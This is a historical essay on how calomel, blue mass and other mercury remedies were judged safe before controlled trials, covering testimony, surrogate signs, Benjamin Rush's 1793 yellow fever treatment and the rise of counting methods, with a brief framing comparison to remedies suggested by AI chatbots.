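# Calomel, Blue Mass and Radium Tonics as Precedents for Untested Remedies Endorsed by AI

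## How remedies were judged safe before controlled trials

Calomel and blue mass were mercury medicines. Calomel is mercurous chloride, a white powder that doctors gave mainly as a purgative. Druggists made blue mass pills by grinding metallic mercury into a paste with liquorice or similar ingredients. Nineteenth-century doctors prescribed both for dozens of unrelated complaints. In the early twentieth century, doctors and manufacturers offered radium, a radioactive metal, in much the same way, in tonics and injections. Respected physicians vouched for these products, which turned out to poison people. Some people now take a remedy because an AI chatbot suggested it or called it safe, which raises the same question of what entitles anyone to call a remedy safe.

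A doctor in 1800 or 1910 judged a remedy's safety by what had happened to earlier patients, what other people reported, what professors and textbooks taught, and a theory of how the drug worked. In the United States, the law required little more. An American Heritage account of sickness in 1884 describes a country with no rigid controls on the sale of drugs and almost no legal limits on who could practise medicine. People could dose themselves with opium, or with compounds of mercury, arsenic and antimony, for as long as they could pay.

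### Experience and testimony

Most illnesses end in recovery whether or not anyone treats them. In *Homoeopathy and Its Kindred Delusions*, a pair of lectures from 1842, the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes put the share at perhaps ninety in a hundred of the cases a doctor saw in daily practice. He asked his audience to imagine a doctor who gave a hundred such patients pills of plain starch. Ninety would recover, two or three of them so soon after taking the pill that anyone would credit it. If the doctor published those cases, readers would have apparent proof that the starch worked. Holmes chose the figure of ninety as an illustration, but his argument holds as long as the number is high.

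A doctor can overlook a poison in the same way. Suppose the doctor gives a drug instead of the starch, and it kills five of the ninety patients who would have recovered. Eighty-five still get well. Unless the doctor knows that ninety would have recovered untreated, the five extra deaths look like deaths from the disease.

Several doctors ran something close to the starch experiment. Holmes describes a hospital trial of homeopathy (treatment with extremely diluted drugs) in Naples, where the staff gave ten patients no medicine, over the homeopath's strong objections. All ten got well. The James Lind Library's *Why treatment comparisons are essential*, an essay on the history of medical testing, describes two later cases. In 1863, Austin Flint gave thirteen rheumatism patients a very dilute bark extract and found that it won "the entire confidence of the patients". At Guy's Hospital in London,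 William Gull treated twenty-one people with rheumatic fever mostly with mint water and came to similar conclusions. Although the groups were small, they show that a patient's gratitude is poor evidence that a drug did anything.

People who do badly on a remedy tend to drop out of the record. In *The Great American Fraud*, his 1905 exposé of the patent-medicine trade, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams observed that the survivor writes a grateful letter, while the man who dies in spite of the medicine, or because of it, "doesn't bear witness to what it did for him". The makers of Doan's Kidney Pills ran an advertisement in one Southern city with a letter from a resident who had died of kidney disease nearly a year earlier.

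When a remedy's failure became known, believers often explained it away. Some seventeenth-century healers treated a wound by putting ointment on the weapon that had caused it, while they washed and bandaged the wound and left it alone. Fabricius Hildanus, one of the best surgeons of the time, recorded that the ointment did not help one woman. According to Holmes, Hildanus thought the Devil worked the cures and concluded that the woman had been too devout to benefit.

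Adding witnesses does not help if they all make the same mistake. In 1796 Elisha Perkins, a Connecticut doctor, announced his "tractors", a pair of pointed metal rods about three inches long. The user drew them lightly over an aching part for about twenty minutes. A list of American supporters named fifty-six people, thirty-four of them physicians and surgeons. Two British doctors, Haygarth and Alderson, then got the same cures with pieces of wood and tobacco-pipe. Holmes points out that buyers had paid five guineas for metal worth perhaps ninepence, and that Perkins had sent free pairs to many clergymen. Neither the buyers nor the clergymen had much reason to look for failures.

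Such witnesses were not always independent of one another. In 1829 the Delaware Register carried a letter in which John Howell, M.D., promised to recommend a Panacea to the public as "a safe and valuable medicine". He based this on a single cure, of a labourer with scrofula (a tubercular swelling of the neck glands), which his son, a medical student, had described to him that morning. The Quack Doctor's *Swaim's Panacea*, a history of a sarsaparilla syrup that William Swaim sold in Philadelphia, quotes a more eminent physician, Nathaniel Chapman, as saying that he first tried the syrup partly because of "professional as well as common report" in its favour, or words very close to these. His endorsement then became part of the professional report on which the next doctor relied. Twenty endorsements produced in this way may contain only two or three separate observations.

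Harm is hard to see for a further reason, which is that the sick are expected to be sick.

Doctors and families blamed a patient's decline on the illness. Swaim's customers took his syrup for syphilis, scrofula and "mercurial disease", the damage from earlier mercury treatment, and the physician William Gibson especially praised it for that last use. Analysis later showed that the syrup contained corrosive sublimate, a highly poisonous mercury salt. Poisoning from the syrup would therefore have caused the same symptoms as the mercurial disease that customers took it to treat.

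Even observers who suspected calomel could not always distinguish its effects from those of illness. Naomi Schoenfeld, in *Musings*, quotes nineteenth-century case notes on two boys. A thirteen-year-old had fits that were attributed to worms and calomel together. A sixteen-year-old had taken a great deal of calomel and laudanum since infancy, and his bones seemed to have stopped growing. Schoenfeld asks whether his growth would have been stunted anyway, which is impossible to tell from the notes.

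Experience is enough to judge a remedy when its effect is large and quick. Ambroise Paré, a sixteenth-century French military surgeon, ran out of the boiling oil that surgeons then poured on battle wounds, saw that the men he treated without it recovered much better, and rightly concluded that the oil did harm. The James Lind Library lists opium's relief of pain as a dramatic benefit and the limb deformities that thalidomide caused as a dramatic harm. It adds that most treatments don't have such dramatic effects, and a doctor's impression is a weak guide to those treatments.

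### Visible effects and doses

Nineteenth-century doctors also relied on a theory that disease upset an internal balance of blood, bile, urine and other fluids, and that a good drug restored it. Crenner (2005), in *Treatment*, a chapter on the Boston practice of the physician Richard Cabot, quotes Nathan Davis, who recalled in 1902 that doctors had once judged drugs by their visible effects on "the various evacuations" and by how the patient felt. By this standard, a drug given to purge a patient worked if it did so.

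A surrogate sign is a visible change that people take as evidence of healing, without proof that patients do better. A syrup might, for example, bring colour to a patient's cheeks while the lungs go on failing. Doctors who gave mercury took heavy salivation as evidence of healing, though it was a symptom of poisoning. An essay published by Gale describes the general pattern, in which Americans took many substances that dramatically altered or masked their symptoms but lacked the healing power people imagined.

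By 1910 doctors were using laboratory measurements to judge remedies. In 1915 Dr Sarah Bond wrote to Cabot about an anaemic patient, reporting only that the haemoglobin was about 50 per cent and had not improved after several weeks of iron and arsenic. Such a measurement can reveal that a drug is failing when the patient's sense of vigour might not. It remains a surrogate until someone checks that patients whose haemoglobin rises also live longer or suffer less.

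Visible improvement could mislead patients who took Salvarsan, an early drug for syphilis. Crenner cites a Boston doctor, Charles Whitney, who complained in 1916 that a first dose sometimes cleared up sores and swellings so fast that patients thought they were cured and stopped coming, while the infection advanced unseen. Whitney wanted to use the blood test for syphilis to convince them that they were still ill.

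Any judgement about a drug also depends on how much a person takes, how often and for how long. A pinch of a hypothetical salt might settle the stomach, while a spoonful every day for a year might destroy the kidneys. In 1912, Cabot advised starting a patient with pernicious anaemia on two drops of Fowler's Solution, an arsenic medicine, after each meal and increasing the dose until nausea and diarrhoea appeared. This method guards against immediate poisoning but not against damage that builds up at doses too low to make the patient feel sick. Buyers of Swaim's Panacea had even less control over the dose, because the ingredients varied from batch to batch and only some bottles contained poison.

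### Control groups and latency

Doctors can avoid most of these errors by comparing treated patients with a control group of similar patients who do not get the treatment. Suppose fifty sailors with a cough take a syrup, fifty similar sailors take none, and a doctor counts the recoveries and deaths in both groups. Natural recovery then affects both groups equally, and the doctor can see whether more of the syrup-takers died.

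The idea of comparing groups of patients is much older than calomel's popularity. More than a thousand years ago, the Persian physician al-Razi bled one group of patients with signs of meningitis and deliberately left another group unbled. Testing Treatments' *Comparing like with like* describes James Lind's 1747 test of six scurvy treatments aboard HMS Salisbury, in which Lind chose patients at a similar stage of the disease and gave them the same basic diet.

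Comparing unlike groups is often worse than making no comparison, because the result looks like evidence. A Boston newspaper in Holmes's day reported that homeopathic hospitals lost about five patients in a hundred and ordinary hospitals lost eleven. Holmes replied that a hospital's death rate depends on which patients it receives. The Paris physician Louis was known for his work on chest diseases, so people dying of consumption kept coming to his wards. A doctor in Brunswick boasted that his own death rate had fallen from six per cent to one per cent since he took up homeopathy, and Holmes inferred that seriously ill patients had stopped sending for him.

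A control group can still miss a harm with a long latency, meaning one that appears long after exposure. Doctors gave the hormone drug diethylstilboestrol, or DES, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and the James Lind Library traces their confidence partly to biased comparisons with the past. Miscarriage is more common in first pregnancies than in later ones, so when a woman lost her first child, took DES and then carried her second to term, the drug seemed to have worked. DES later caused cancer in some of the daughters, which even a careful doctor would have missed by watching only the mothers.

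### Three claims in the word "safe"

People who call a remedy safe may be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

The easiest argument to make for a remedy's safety is that no harm has been reported. George Berkeley, the philosopher and bishop, made it in the 1740s for tar water, which he prepared by stirring a quart of tar into a gallon of water and pouring off the liquid after two days. He recommended it for smallpox, asthma, scurvy, gout and many other conditions, and wrote that he had known children to drink it for more than six months "without any inconvenience". That may be true, but it would be equally true if other children had fallen ill and stopped drinking it, and their parents had never written to him.

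To say that "harm was looked for and not found", somebody must have sought out the people who took the remedy, including those who got worse. A committee of the Philadelphia Medical Society did this for Swaim's Panacea in the late 1820s. It gathered numerous cases, with outcomes ranging from no effect to "a most violent and alarming bowel complaint" to death. Without a control group, the committee could not say how many of the deaths the syrup had caused, but the discovery that it contained corrosive sublimate, a poisonous mercury compound, made it a much more likely cause. If the committee had found no harm, the value of that result would have depended on how many people it traced and for how long, since a small or short search can easily miss a rare or slow harm.

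The claim that a drug's benefit exceeds its harm matters most to a patient, and it can be true of a drug that everyone knows is unpleasant. Quinine worked against malaria, though doses large enough to bring down a fever made the ears ring. A starch pill is useless but harmless in itself, and is dangerous only to someone who takes it instead of a treatment that works.

The balance also changes with the patient. A woman asked Cabot for Salvarsan, which was moderately toxic, and he told her that she did not need it because she had not tested positive for syphilis. The drug would have exposed her to risk without benefit. A cure-all is particularly hard to defend because its supporters have to show a favourable balance separately for each of the many unrelated diseases they recommend it for. Berkeley anticipated the complaint that a thing good for so much might be good for nothing, and he answered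 by appealing to "time and experiment".

### Quacks and sincere doctors

Some sellers of these remedies were dishonest or did not care whether their claims were true. Swaim claimed that his Panacea contained no mercury. Perkins's son Benjamin left Britain with more than ten thousand pounds from selling tractors, although Holmes conceded that some might doubt whether the tractors were a deliberate fraud.

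Berkeley published his remedy because he thought charity obliged him to. Holmes, who admired him, said he should first have asked experienced physicians to repeat his trials. That was sound advice, but medical training didn't guarantee good judgment either. Richard Wiseman, whom Holmes calls the best English surgical writer of his day, testified that he had seen many hundreds of people cured of scrofula by the king's touch.

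A doctor's honesty is a reason to believe that he saw what he describes, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. Sincere endorsements also helped a seller more than any he could invent. Chapman, who had endorsed Swaim's Panacea, eventually wrote that wider experience had convinced him that he had overrated it, and that he had long since stopped prescribing it. Gibson admitted that several patients had salivated after taking it. But their earlier praise was already in print, and The Quack Doctor records that they could not stop Swaim from using their names.

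## Calomel and blue mass become general remedies, 1600s to 1820s

The corrosive sublimate in Swaim's Panacea and calomel are both white compounds of mercury and chlorine, but corrosive sublimate (HgCl2) contains half as much mercury for each atom of chlorine as calomel (Hg2Cl2). A litre of water at room temperature dissolves roughly 70 grams of corrosive sublimate but only about two milligrams of calomel. A mercury salt has to dissolve before the gut can absorb it, so a patient could survive a spoonful of calomel but die from a much smaller amount of corrosive sublimate. *The Remedial Value of Mercury* (1872), by the Kentucky physician Lunsford Yandell, describes a colleague who gave cholera patients calomel by the tablespoon in 1833. Most of it passed through them unaltered, in balls coated with mucus.

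Druggists made calomel by grinding corrosive sublimate, a related poison, with metallic mercury and heating the mixture until calomel rose as a vapour and settled as a white crust. If the two ingredients had not fully combined, the crust also contained some corrosive sublimate, which looked just like the calomel. Washing the powdered crust removed it, because only the corrosive sublimate dissolved.

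*Accidental Poisoning with Bad Calomel in France*, a notice published in January 1849, describes a patient's death from contaminated calomel. A doctor ordered twelve grains of calomel (a little under 0.8 grams) in a gummy emulsion, one spoonful every hour. The first spoonful moved the patient's bowels. After the second, he passed large quantities of mucus and then began to convulse. He took a third and was dead by noon the next day. The mixture contained three or four grains of corrosive sublimate. Calomel from the same chemist's shop contained it in the same proportion, so the stock was already contaminated before the emulsion was mixed.

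The notice adds a simple purity test, which involves rubbing a little calomel and ether on clean copper. Any corrosive sublimate dissolves in the ether and leaves a bright film of mercury on the copper. This would reveal contamination, but not whether pure calomel was safe.

Druggists made blue mass from liquid mercury. The Edinburgh New Dispensatory of 1789 gives a recipe for "quicksilver pills" that calls for two drams of purified mercury (about 7.8 grams), two drams of liquorice extract as thick as honey, and one dram of powdered liquorice. Mercury made up two-fifths of the mass by weight. The druggist rubbed the mercury into the extract until he could see no more globules, then mixed in the powder. Recipes differed between druggists, and the strength of the pills varied.

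Rubbing the mercury mattered because liquid mercury mostly passes through the gut unabsorbed. In *A View of the Mercurial Practice in Febrile Diseases*, his 1805 address as president of the Massachusetts Medical Society, John Warren mentioned people who swallowed an ounce or two of the liquid metal a day to ward off contagion. He wondered why grinding turned such an inert metal into an active drug. A Dr Glover had washed the ground mixture with water and found a black oxide instead of liquid metal, which convinced Warren that the mercury had combined with oxygen. Grinding also breaks the metal into tiny droplets, exposing much more of its surface.

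### From syphilis to almost everything

Doctors first used mercury in ointments for skin diseases. Warren repeats Astruc's earlier suggestion that they tried it on syphilis because syphilis also often produced skin eruptions. Doctors extended it to other diseases by similar analogies. In about 1735 they began giving mercury for "throat distemper", an ulcerating sore throat, and in 1745 two colonial physicians gave it for smallpox. Its apparent success in sore throats led others to try it in pleurisy, pneumonia, quinsy and rheumatism. Mercury then fell out of favour until the yellow fever epidemics of the 1790s, when dissections seemed to show that the fever attacked the liver, which doctors already believed mercury acted on.

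By 1805, according to Warren, Boston doctors were using mercury for almost every kind of fever. People also took blue mass for constipation, toothache, tuberculosis, worms and the pains of childbirth, and Abraham Lincoln later took it for melancholy.

Some of the evidence behind these uses was very weak. Yandell retells a story from Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, about a boy with a dangerous fever that his physician blamed on worms. The boy refused to drink anything but small beer, so Boyle advised shaking the beer with quicksilver, and the boy soon recovered. Hardly any of the mercury would have dissolved in the beer, so he probably recovered on his own.

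These uses shared a theory that mercury cleared the body of harmful matter and roused its organs to throw off disease. Warren describes several versions. An older school had imagined heavy globules of mercury forcing their way through blocked vessels. Others thought mercury neutralised the poison of a contagious disease. Warren himself preferred to call it a stimulant that quickened the pulse, bowels and glands, and might also supply the blood with oxygen. He also drew on the surgeon John Hunter's principle that two general diseases cannot occupy the body at once. On this view, mercury caused an "artificial disease" that drove out the original one.

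This theory seems to rule out few illnesses, if any. Warren could not decide whether yellow fever was "inflammatory" or "putrid", two types that doctors usually treated in opposite ways. He thought the question less important because he believed mercury worked for both.

Patients were more suspicious of mercury than doctors were. The first New England doctors to use it hid it from their patients, and people blamed the drug for any disease that appeared in the ten or fifteen years after they took it. In 1774 a Dr Latham filled a hospital by advertising smallpox inoculation without mercury. One patient had the pills analysed, the analyst recovered mercury from them, and public outcry soon ended the business. Warren calls the public's suspicion a prejudice. People surely blamed mercury for some illnesses it hadn't caused, but neither doctors nor the public had followed patients for ten years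 to find out which.

Doses rose as doctors' confidence grew. Warren says that doctors had once considered one or two grains a day the safe limit, but that some now gave one or two hundred. One of his patients took 287 grains (about 18.6 grams) of calomel in eight days and also had eight ounces of mercury ointment rubbed into the skin. Warren had the patient's blood and saliva tested for mercury. The tests found none, but he reasonably suspected that they had missed it.

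Doctors had been giving very large doses of calomel since at least the eighteenth century. *Doses of Calomel in Days of Yore*, an 1826 note, summarises an eighteenth-century dissertation in which one doctor began with 15 grains, increased the dose to 20, 30 and then 60 (nearly 4 grams), and continued at that dose until the patient salivated. Another advised stopping at 20 grains.

### What mercury does in the body

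Most of a swallowed dose of calomel leaves in the stool. Reactions in the gut turn a small part into soluble mercury salts, which pass into the blood. Patients also absorbed mercury from ointments and from breathing metallic mercury's vapour, which enters the blood easily through the lungs.

Once in the blood, mercury binds tightly to sulphur, which many proteins contain. An enzyme with mercury attached may stop working, and enough damaged enzymes will kill a cell.

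The effects depend on where the mercury collects. In the gut it inflames the lining and causes cramps and sometimes bloody diarrhoea. In the mouth it causes heavy salivation, swollen and ulcerated gums, and loose teeth. In the worst cases part of the cheek dies and falls away. The kidneys collect more mercury than any other organ, and there the mercury kills the cells lining the fine tubes where urine forms. Mercury vapour reaches the brain, where long exposure causes tremor, sleeplessness and irritability.

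The body takes weeks or months to clear the mercury it has absorbed, so doses add up. A sore mouth may appear within days, while damage to the kidneys and nerves can build up before anyone notices. Mercury can also cross the placenta and harm an unborn child.

### How poisoning came to look like recovery

Calomel had obvious effects on the bowels and the mouth. Doctors believed that many illnesses came from a sluggish liver, so they took dark or green stools as proof that calomel had released trapped bile. Experiments on dogs later suggested that calomel reduced the flow of bile. Yandell knew of these experiments in 1872 but trusted a hundred years of bedside experience more.

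Salivation was an even more persuasive sign. As a student in Baltimore in the 1820s, Yandell walked through wards that stank of the patients' mercurial breath, past rows of people with swollen faces and bowls under their chins. Their doctor was pleased when they salivated. If calomel by mouth didn't make them do so, he rubbed mercury ointment into their thighs as well. Yandell explains that patients with acute diseases usually began to recover at about the time they began to salivate, so doctors naturally inferred that the salivation had cured them.

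The inference fails because a patient has to live long enough to salivate. Suppose a hundred people take calomel on the first day of a fever that will kill thirty of them, twenty-five by the end of the fourth day. Salivation starts on the fifth day in everyone still alive. Seventy of these seventy-five patients (93 per cent) recover, while all twenty-five who never salivated are dead. The doctor would see this pattern even if the mercury had done nothing. He might then give the next patient more calomel to bring on salivation sooner.

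### Benjamin Rush and the yellow fever of 1793

Benjamin Rush was a signer of the Declaration of Independence, a professor of medicine and the most popular doctor in Philadelphia when yellow fever broke out there in August 1793. Yellow fever is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, though no one knew this at the time. Most people who catch it get better within a few days. A minority then relapse with jaundice and bleeding, and about half of those die.

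Rush first tried the usual strengthening remedies, including wine and Peruvian bark (the source of quinine). He admits in *Medical Inquiries and Observations, Vol. 3* that ten of his first thirteen patients died. He added cold baths, and three of the next four died. He then reread an old manuscript about a fever in Virginia in 1741, in which a Dr Mitchell recommended purging even patients whose pulse he could barely feel. Rush remembered that an army surgeon, Thomas Young, gave soldiers ten grains of calomel with ten of jalap, a purgative root. Rush had protested that the dose was too strong, but had come to think it as safe as ordinary salts.

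Rush raised the jalap to fifteen grains and ordered a dose every six hours until the patient had four or five large evacuations. Each dose contained about 0.65 grams of calomel. By his account it cured four of the first five patients who took it. One of them, a block-maker named Richard Spain, had had no pulse for twelve hours, and a neighbour had already complained that Rush was neglecting to have the funeral arranged. Spain swallowed eighty grains of calomel over about three days.

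On 3 September Rush gave the recipe to the city's College of Physicians and assured the public that the disease was no longer incurable. Duke University's *Malignant Fever* records that he wrote to his wife two days later about his "mercurial antidote". A newspaper published the recipe on 12 September, according to Duke University's *Federal Gazette, Rush's Cure*. Apothecaries sold the powders with printed directions, and hundreds of healthy people bought them to keep at home.

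Rush claimed in *An Account of the Origin, Symptoms and Treatment of the Epidemic Fever*, in a letter of 3 October to a former pupil, that he had saved more than ninety-nine patients in a hundred before his own recent illness. His later book applies that figure to people who came to him on the first day of their illness, before 15 September. For the rest of the epidemic, he claimed he lost no more than one in twenty of those he saw on the first day and attended regularly, excluding patients already worn down by nursing others. He thought purging and bleeding had probably saved at least 6,000 lives.

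Rush regretted that he could not list these patients, most of whom were poor people whose names he didn't know, so the figures are impossible to check. There are also good reasons to doubt them. He wrote in his notebook on 10 September that he had visited or prescribed for a hundred patients that day and lost none, but someone he saw on the 10th could easily have died on the 13th. He also insisted that yellow fever was the only fever in the city. Other doctors thought that many people merely had colds or common autumn fevers, and Rush would have counted any of them who took the powders and recovered as cures. Many patients who came on the first day would have recovered anyway.

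He had an explanation for almost every failure. If the purge seemed to do harm early in the disease, he believed the patient had not taken enough of it or had not been bled. When deaths rose, he blamed, among other things, rival doctors, slow bleeders, careless nurses and despair. Some of these may have been real causes, but with so many to choose from, he could have explained any number of deaths without faulting the treatment. After 10 September he also bled nineteen in twenty of his patients, taking more than a hundred ounces from some within a week, so his later results can't show what the calomel did by itself.

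He grew more confident when he noticed that all but one of the patients who salivated had recovered. He had treated salivation as a minor side effect, but now he tried to produce it as fast as he could. He later found support from two doctors abroad. Dr Wade in Bengal had lost none of the patients whose salivary glands were affected by the mercury, and Dr Chisholm in Grenada had lost one of forty-eight. Both figures, like his own, leave out patients who died before their mouths became sore.

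Rush also printed a register of the city's deaths for each day from 1 August to 9 November. On 10 September, the day of his hopeful notebook entry, 29 people died. The worst day was 11 October, when 119 died, a month after the newspaper published his recipe. Of the 3,881 deaths in the register, 3,266 came after the day of publication. Adding the missing returns from several graveyards brought the total to 4,044.

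These numbers don't show that the powders killed people, because the epidemic was still spreading. Rush argued that about six times as many people were ill in mid-October as in mid-September, while deaths had only doubled. His argument would be strong if anyone had counted the sick, but the "six times" was a guess.

The death toll of 4,044 counts against Rush's more general claims. If one in twenty patients died, that many deaths would require about 81,000 patients, and Philadelphia had only about 50,000 people before many fled. Either very few of the sick received the treatment as he described it, or it worked much less well than he thought. He said that its use had become almost universal by mid-October. The epidemic faded after rain and cold weather arrived on 15 October, and he attributed much of the decline to the weather.

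For comparison, Rush pointed to Bush-hill, a hospital outside the city under a French physician, where calomel and jalap were not among the listed medicines. Between 22 September and 6 November, 448 of its 807 patients died, or 56 per cent. Rush cited two witnesses who said that most patients arrived there early in the disease. But the two groups of patients were not comparable, because Bush-hill served the poor and Rush's private practice included many mild cases.

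### The quarrel with William Cobbett

Some of Rush's colleagues objected at once. Critics compared his powders to arsenic and called them a dose for a horse. Rush conceded that the powders sometimes caused twenty or thirty stools in a day, but denied that this could easily endanger life. In fact, losing that much fluid can kill someone who is already vomiting and feverish.

The French physician Jean Devèze compared the bodies of patients who had received Rush's treatment with those of patients who had not. Davis recounts in *William Cobbett* that Devèze called Rush's powders "very fatal medicines". He could see damaged organs in the autopsies, but could not learn from them how many people had survived each treatment. In response to a similar charge, Rush fairly pointed out that yellow fever inflamed the stomach even in patients who had taken no mercury.

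The most famous attack came when the fever returned in 1797. William Cobbett, an English journalist in Philadelphia, hated bloodletting and Rush's political party. From late August his newspaper, *Porcupine's Gazette*, mocked Rush as "Doctor Sangrado", after a physician in the novel *Gil Blas* who bleeds his patients. Davis says that Cobbett relied mainly on abuse and satire rather than the medical arguments of Devèze and others. But after Rush sued him for libel, Cobbett did reprint an anonymous article on Rush's conduct in 1793 by another Philadelphia physician, William Currie.

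The court heard the case in December 1799 while Cobbett was away in New York. The jury took two hours to award Rush $5,000, and Davis puts Cobbett's total losses at nearly twice that. Mount Vernon's article on *Porcupine's Gazette* dates the verdict to 14 December, the day George Washington died after doctors treating his throat infection had removed more than eighty ounces of his blood.

Much of the argument at the trial was about whether Cobbett had acted with malice, so the verdict did not settle any question about calomel. Rush's admirers could also easily ignore Cobbett because of his politics. According to Mount Vernon, Rush's reputation and practice suffered even though he won.

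### The best case for calomel

A careful doctor in 1805 could still have defended calomel. He could have argued that mercury seemed to work better against syphilis than anything else he had. Calomel was also a dependable purge, and Rush reported giving it to children, frail patients and pregnant women without harm. Its most common ill effect was a sore mouth, which the doctor could take as a sign to stop. Rush had tried the rival treatments for yellow fever and they had failed badly, while physicians as far apart as Bengal, Grenada and New York reported success with mercury.

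This was a reasonable case by the standards of the time, but each part was weaker than it looked. Syphilis sores often heal without treatment while the infection continues. A sore mouth is an unreliable warning of kidney damage, and a doctor who wanted his patients to salivate would not have stopped the mercury when he saw one. The reports of safety in pregnancy were based on women who neither died nor miscarried, and included little about how their children developed. The distant physicians had worked separately, but they judged mercury by the same misleading signs.

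Warren supported the mercurial treatment but was more candid about it than most. He said that doctors still lacked many of the facts they needed to know when mercury was safe, and that indiscriminate use had already done much damage. He hoped that someone would distinguish the diseases in which it helped from those in which it did harm. In 1863 the surgeon general of the US Army removed calomel from the army's medical supplies.

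## The dispute over calomel, 1820s to 1870s

Doctors had been complaining about mercury for more than fifty years when the surgeon general acted. In 1809 a London critic, writing in *Book Reviews*, called its very general use a matter of "universal notoriety" and remarked that young women who had once dreaded the least taint on their breath now sometimes took enough mercury to make themselves salivate. Most medical critics accepted mercury for syphilis, and often as an occasional purge, but objected to its use for almost everything else. Their evidence was mostly striking cases from their own practice, the same kind of evidence that had made calomel popular.

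### Critics within the profession

James Hamilton, professor of midwifery at Edinburgh, published *Observations on the Use and Abuse of Mercurial Medicines in Various Diseases* in 1819. One of his cases was a mother of four who had taken blue pills for a fortnight. Four years later, after a miscarriage, she began to salivate and continued for more than a year. Hamilton blamed the pills. An anonymous critic replied in *Dr. Hamilton's Observations on the Use and Abuse of Mercurial Medicines* (1820) that medical writers recognised nearly thirty kinds of salivation with other causes, and used her case to ridicule Hamilton's whole collection. The critic was probably right about this woman, since the body clears most of a short course of mercury within months.

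The critic's own evidence was no better. He claimed that prudent doctors saw such effects less than once in a hundred times, but cited no count. He also took the poor sales of an earlier book against mercury, by a Dr Mills of Dublin, as a sign that the drug deserved its reputation.

Hamilton gave one count, and it weakened his case against calomel. He had tried the drug for croup, a childhood disease that can block the windpipe, because the usual remedies often failed. One seven-year-old took 133 grains (about 8.6 grams) in sixty hours. By his count, calomel failed in four cases out of fifty, yet he advised other doctors not to use it. The critic asked why anyone should give up a treatment that saved forty-six children in fifty.

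Neither man knew how many of the fifty would have recovered without calomel. Hamilton had also decided that if a child got better without passing dark green stools, the child had never had true croup. Such a rule lets a doctor reclassify cases that don't fit his view after he knows the outcome.

Hamilton had a better argument about bowel complaints. He suggested that small doses of calomel might only seem to help, because the benefit came from the diet and opium that doctors prescribed with it, while the calomel passed through unchanged. The critic mocked this idea, but it was reasonable, since calomel barely dissolves and opium does check diarrhoea. A doctor could have tested the idea by giving some patients the diet and opium alone. Hamilton was less suspicious of his own favourite remedy, muriate of lime (calcium chloride). He promised that people with liver complaints who took it steadily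 would not be disappointed, although he admitted that they would feel no effect.

Another Hamilton, F. H. Hamilton of Auburn, New York, attacked the belief that salivation cured fevers. He did so in a March 1837 address to the Cayuga Medical Society, published as *Medical Topography, Climate and Disease of Western New York*. Patients with intermittent fever, usually malaria, went through repeated rounds of chills, heat and sweating. Any doctor with twenty years' experience, he said, had seen salivation stop as the hot stage approached and return with the sweating, several days in a row. He concluded that his colleagues had mistaken the effect for the cause, and that patients salivated because the fever was easing. A sequence that repeats in the same patient is stronger evidence than one recovery after one dose. Calomel may still have helped the fever in some other way, but the pattern Hamilton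 described makes salivation a poor reason to give more of it.

He also described patients whom mercury had left ruined by ulcers, and whose condition helped quacks, but he did not say how many there were. His evidence that fevers did well with little calomel was his own record in Auburn, where he had never lost a fever patient. But by his own account Auburn's fevers were unusually mild, and the village of more than 4,000 people had once gone three months without a burial. He called calomel indispensable in the marshy country around Syracuse and Montezuma, where fevers killed many more people.

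The London lecturer Dr Sigmond examined the other sign that doctors relied on, the state of the bowels. *Mercury, Blue-Pill, & Calomel*, an 1840 review of his book, quotes his observation that calomel often caused the foul smell people took as proof they needed more of it, so a doctor who reasoned this way would never find a point at which to stop. Patients also dosed themselves. Sigmond describes a diner whose friend recommends a pill, saying he has taken it twice a week for five years without an ache or pain. The diner takes it week after week until his digestion is damaged, then goes from one London physician to the next for tonics.

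The reviewer thought this portrait slightly exaggerated. Sigmond partly made the same error himself. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that when calomel made children's stools smell worse, this generally proved the drug was acting properly, because the body seemed to be expelling something harmful.

### The herbal practitioners

Some schools of healers outside the regular profession refused to give mercury. Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer, taught families to treat themselves with steam baths, cayenne pepper and lobelia, a plant that causes vomiting. The Eclectics, a later group with their own medical colleges, also relied chiefly on plants. The 1860 American article *On the Injurious Effects of Mercury in the Treatment of Disease* admits that people in the western states commonly called a regular physician a "calomel doctor", and that the Eclectics, whom the writer considered ignorant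 quacks, were thriving as a result.

These healers argued that mineral drugs were poisons and plants were not, which is a bad guide to safety, since hemlock and foxglove are poisonous plants. Their extensive testimony is harder to dismiss. An Eclectic textbook on the website Henriette's Herbal cites fifty years of practice by nearly ten thousand practitioners, who knew mercury's lasting effects mainly from patients whom other doctors had dosed with it. The textbook does not give death rates for the practitioners' own patients.

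Even so, the herbalists had unintentionally created something close to a control group. Thousands of Americans had the same fevers without taking calomel, often in the same towns as people who took it. A comparison would have needed care, because the two groups may have differed in wealth and in how sick they were, and the herbalists' emetics could also do harm. But regular doctors regarded the herbalists as impostors and had little interest in their results.

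### Louis, Bigelow and a new standard of proof

Pierre Louis, a Paris physician, thought that doctors should settle disputes about treatment by counting. He recorded the course of the disease in every patient, grouped the patients by treatment, and compared the results. His best-known study using this method was of bloodletting in pneumonia. Because bleeding was so standard, he compared patients bled early in the disease with patients bled later.

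Satchwell, in *General Treatment of Fevers and Acute Internal Inflammations* (1872), quotes Louis's finding that, other things being equal, patients bled in the first few days recovered four or five days sooner than those bled later. Louis concluded that bleeding had some effect, but much less than doctors usually imagined, and that it could not cut the disease short unless done at the very start.

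Even this modest benefit may not have been real. Suppose that bleeding does nothing, and that pneumonia lasts 4, 8, 12 or 16 days in equal numbers of patients. A group bled on the second day includes all four kinds of patient and averages 10 days of illness. A group first bled on the sixth day excludes those who recovered on the fourth, so it averages 12. Early bleeding would then seem to shorten the illness by two days. The same flaw can make early bleeding look more dangerous than it is, because a patient who dies on the third day can only belong to the early group. Louis also could not learn from this comparison how patients would have done without bleeding.

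His method was still a great advance because other people could inspect the groups and find the flaw, which they couldn't do with the patients Benjamin Rush remembered saving in 1793.

In an 1835 address to the Massachusetts Medical Society, the American physician Jacob Bigelow argued that many diseases were "self-limited". Measles and whooping cough, he said, ended on their own after a course that no known treatment could shorten. His argument, like Holmes's seven years later, implied that a recovery did not by itself show that a drug had worked.

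Together, these ideas suggested that calomel needed a test with a control group that counted lasting injuries as well as deaths.

Even before Louis published, some army surgeons in Britain had begun something similar for syphilis, treating soldiers without mercury under instructions from Sir James M'Grigor. James Hamilton protested against extending the experiment to private patients, who, unlike soldiers, could not be made to stay in bed on a vegetable diet. Hamilton's critic of 1820, though hostile on everything else, had once agreed with him that mercury was the only safe cure for syphilis, but was now waiting for the army's report before deciding. The critic did not ask for a similar experiment on fevers or liver complaints.

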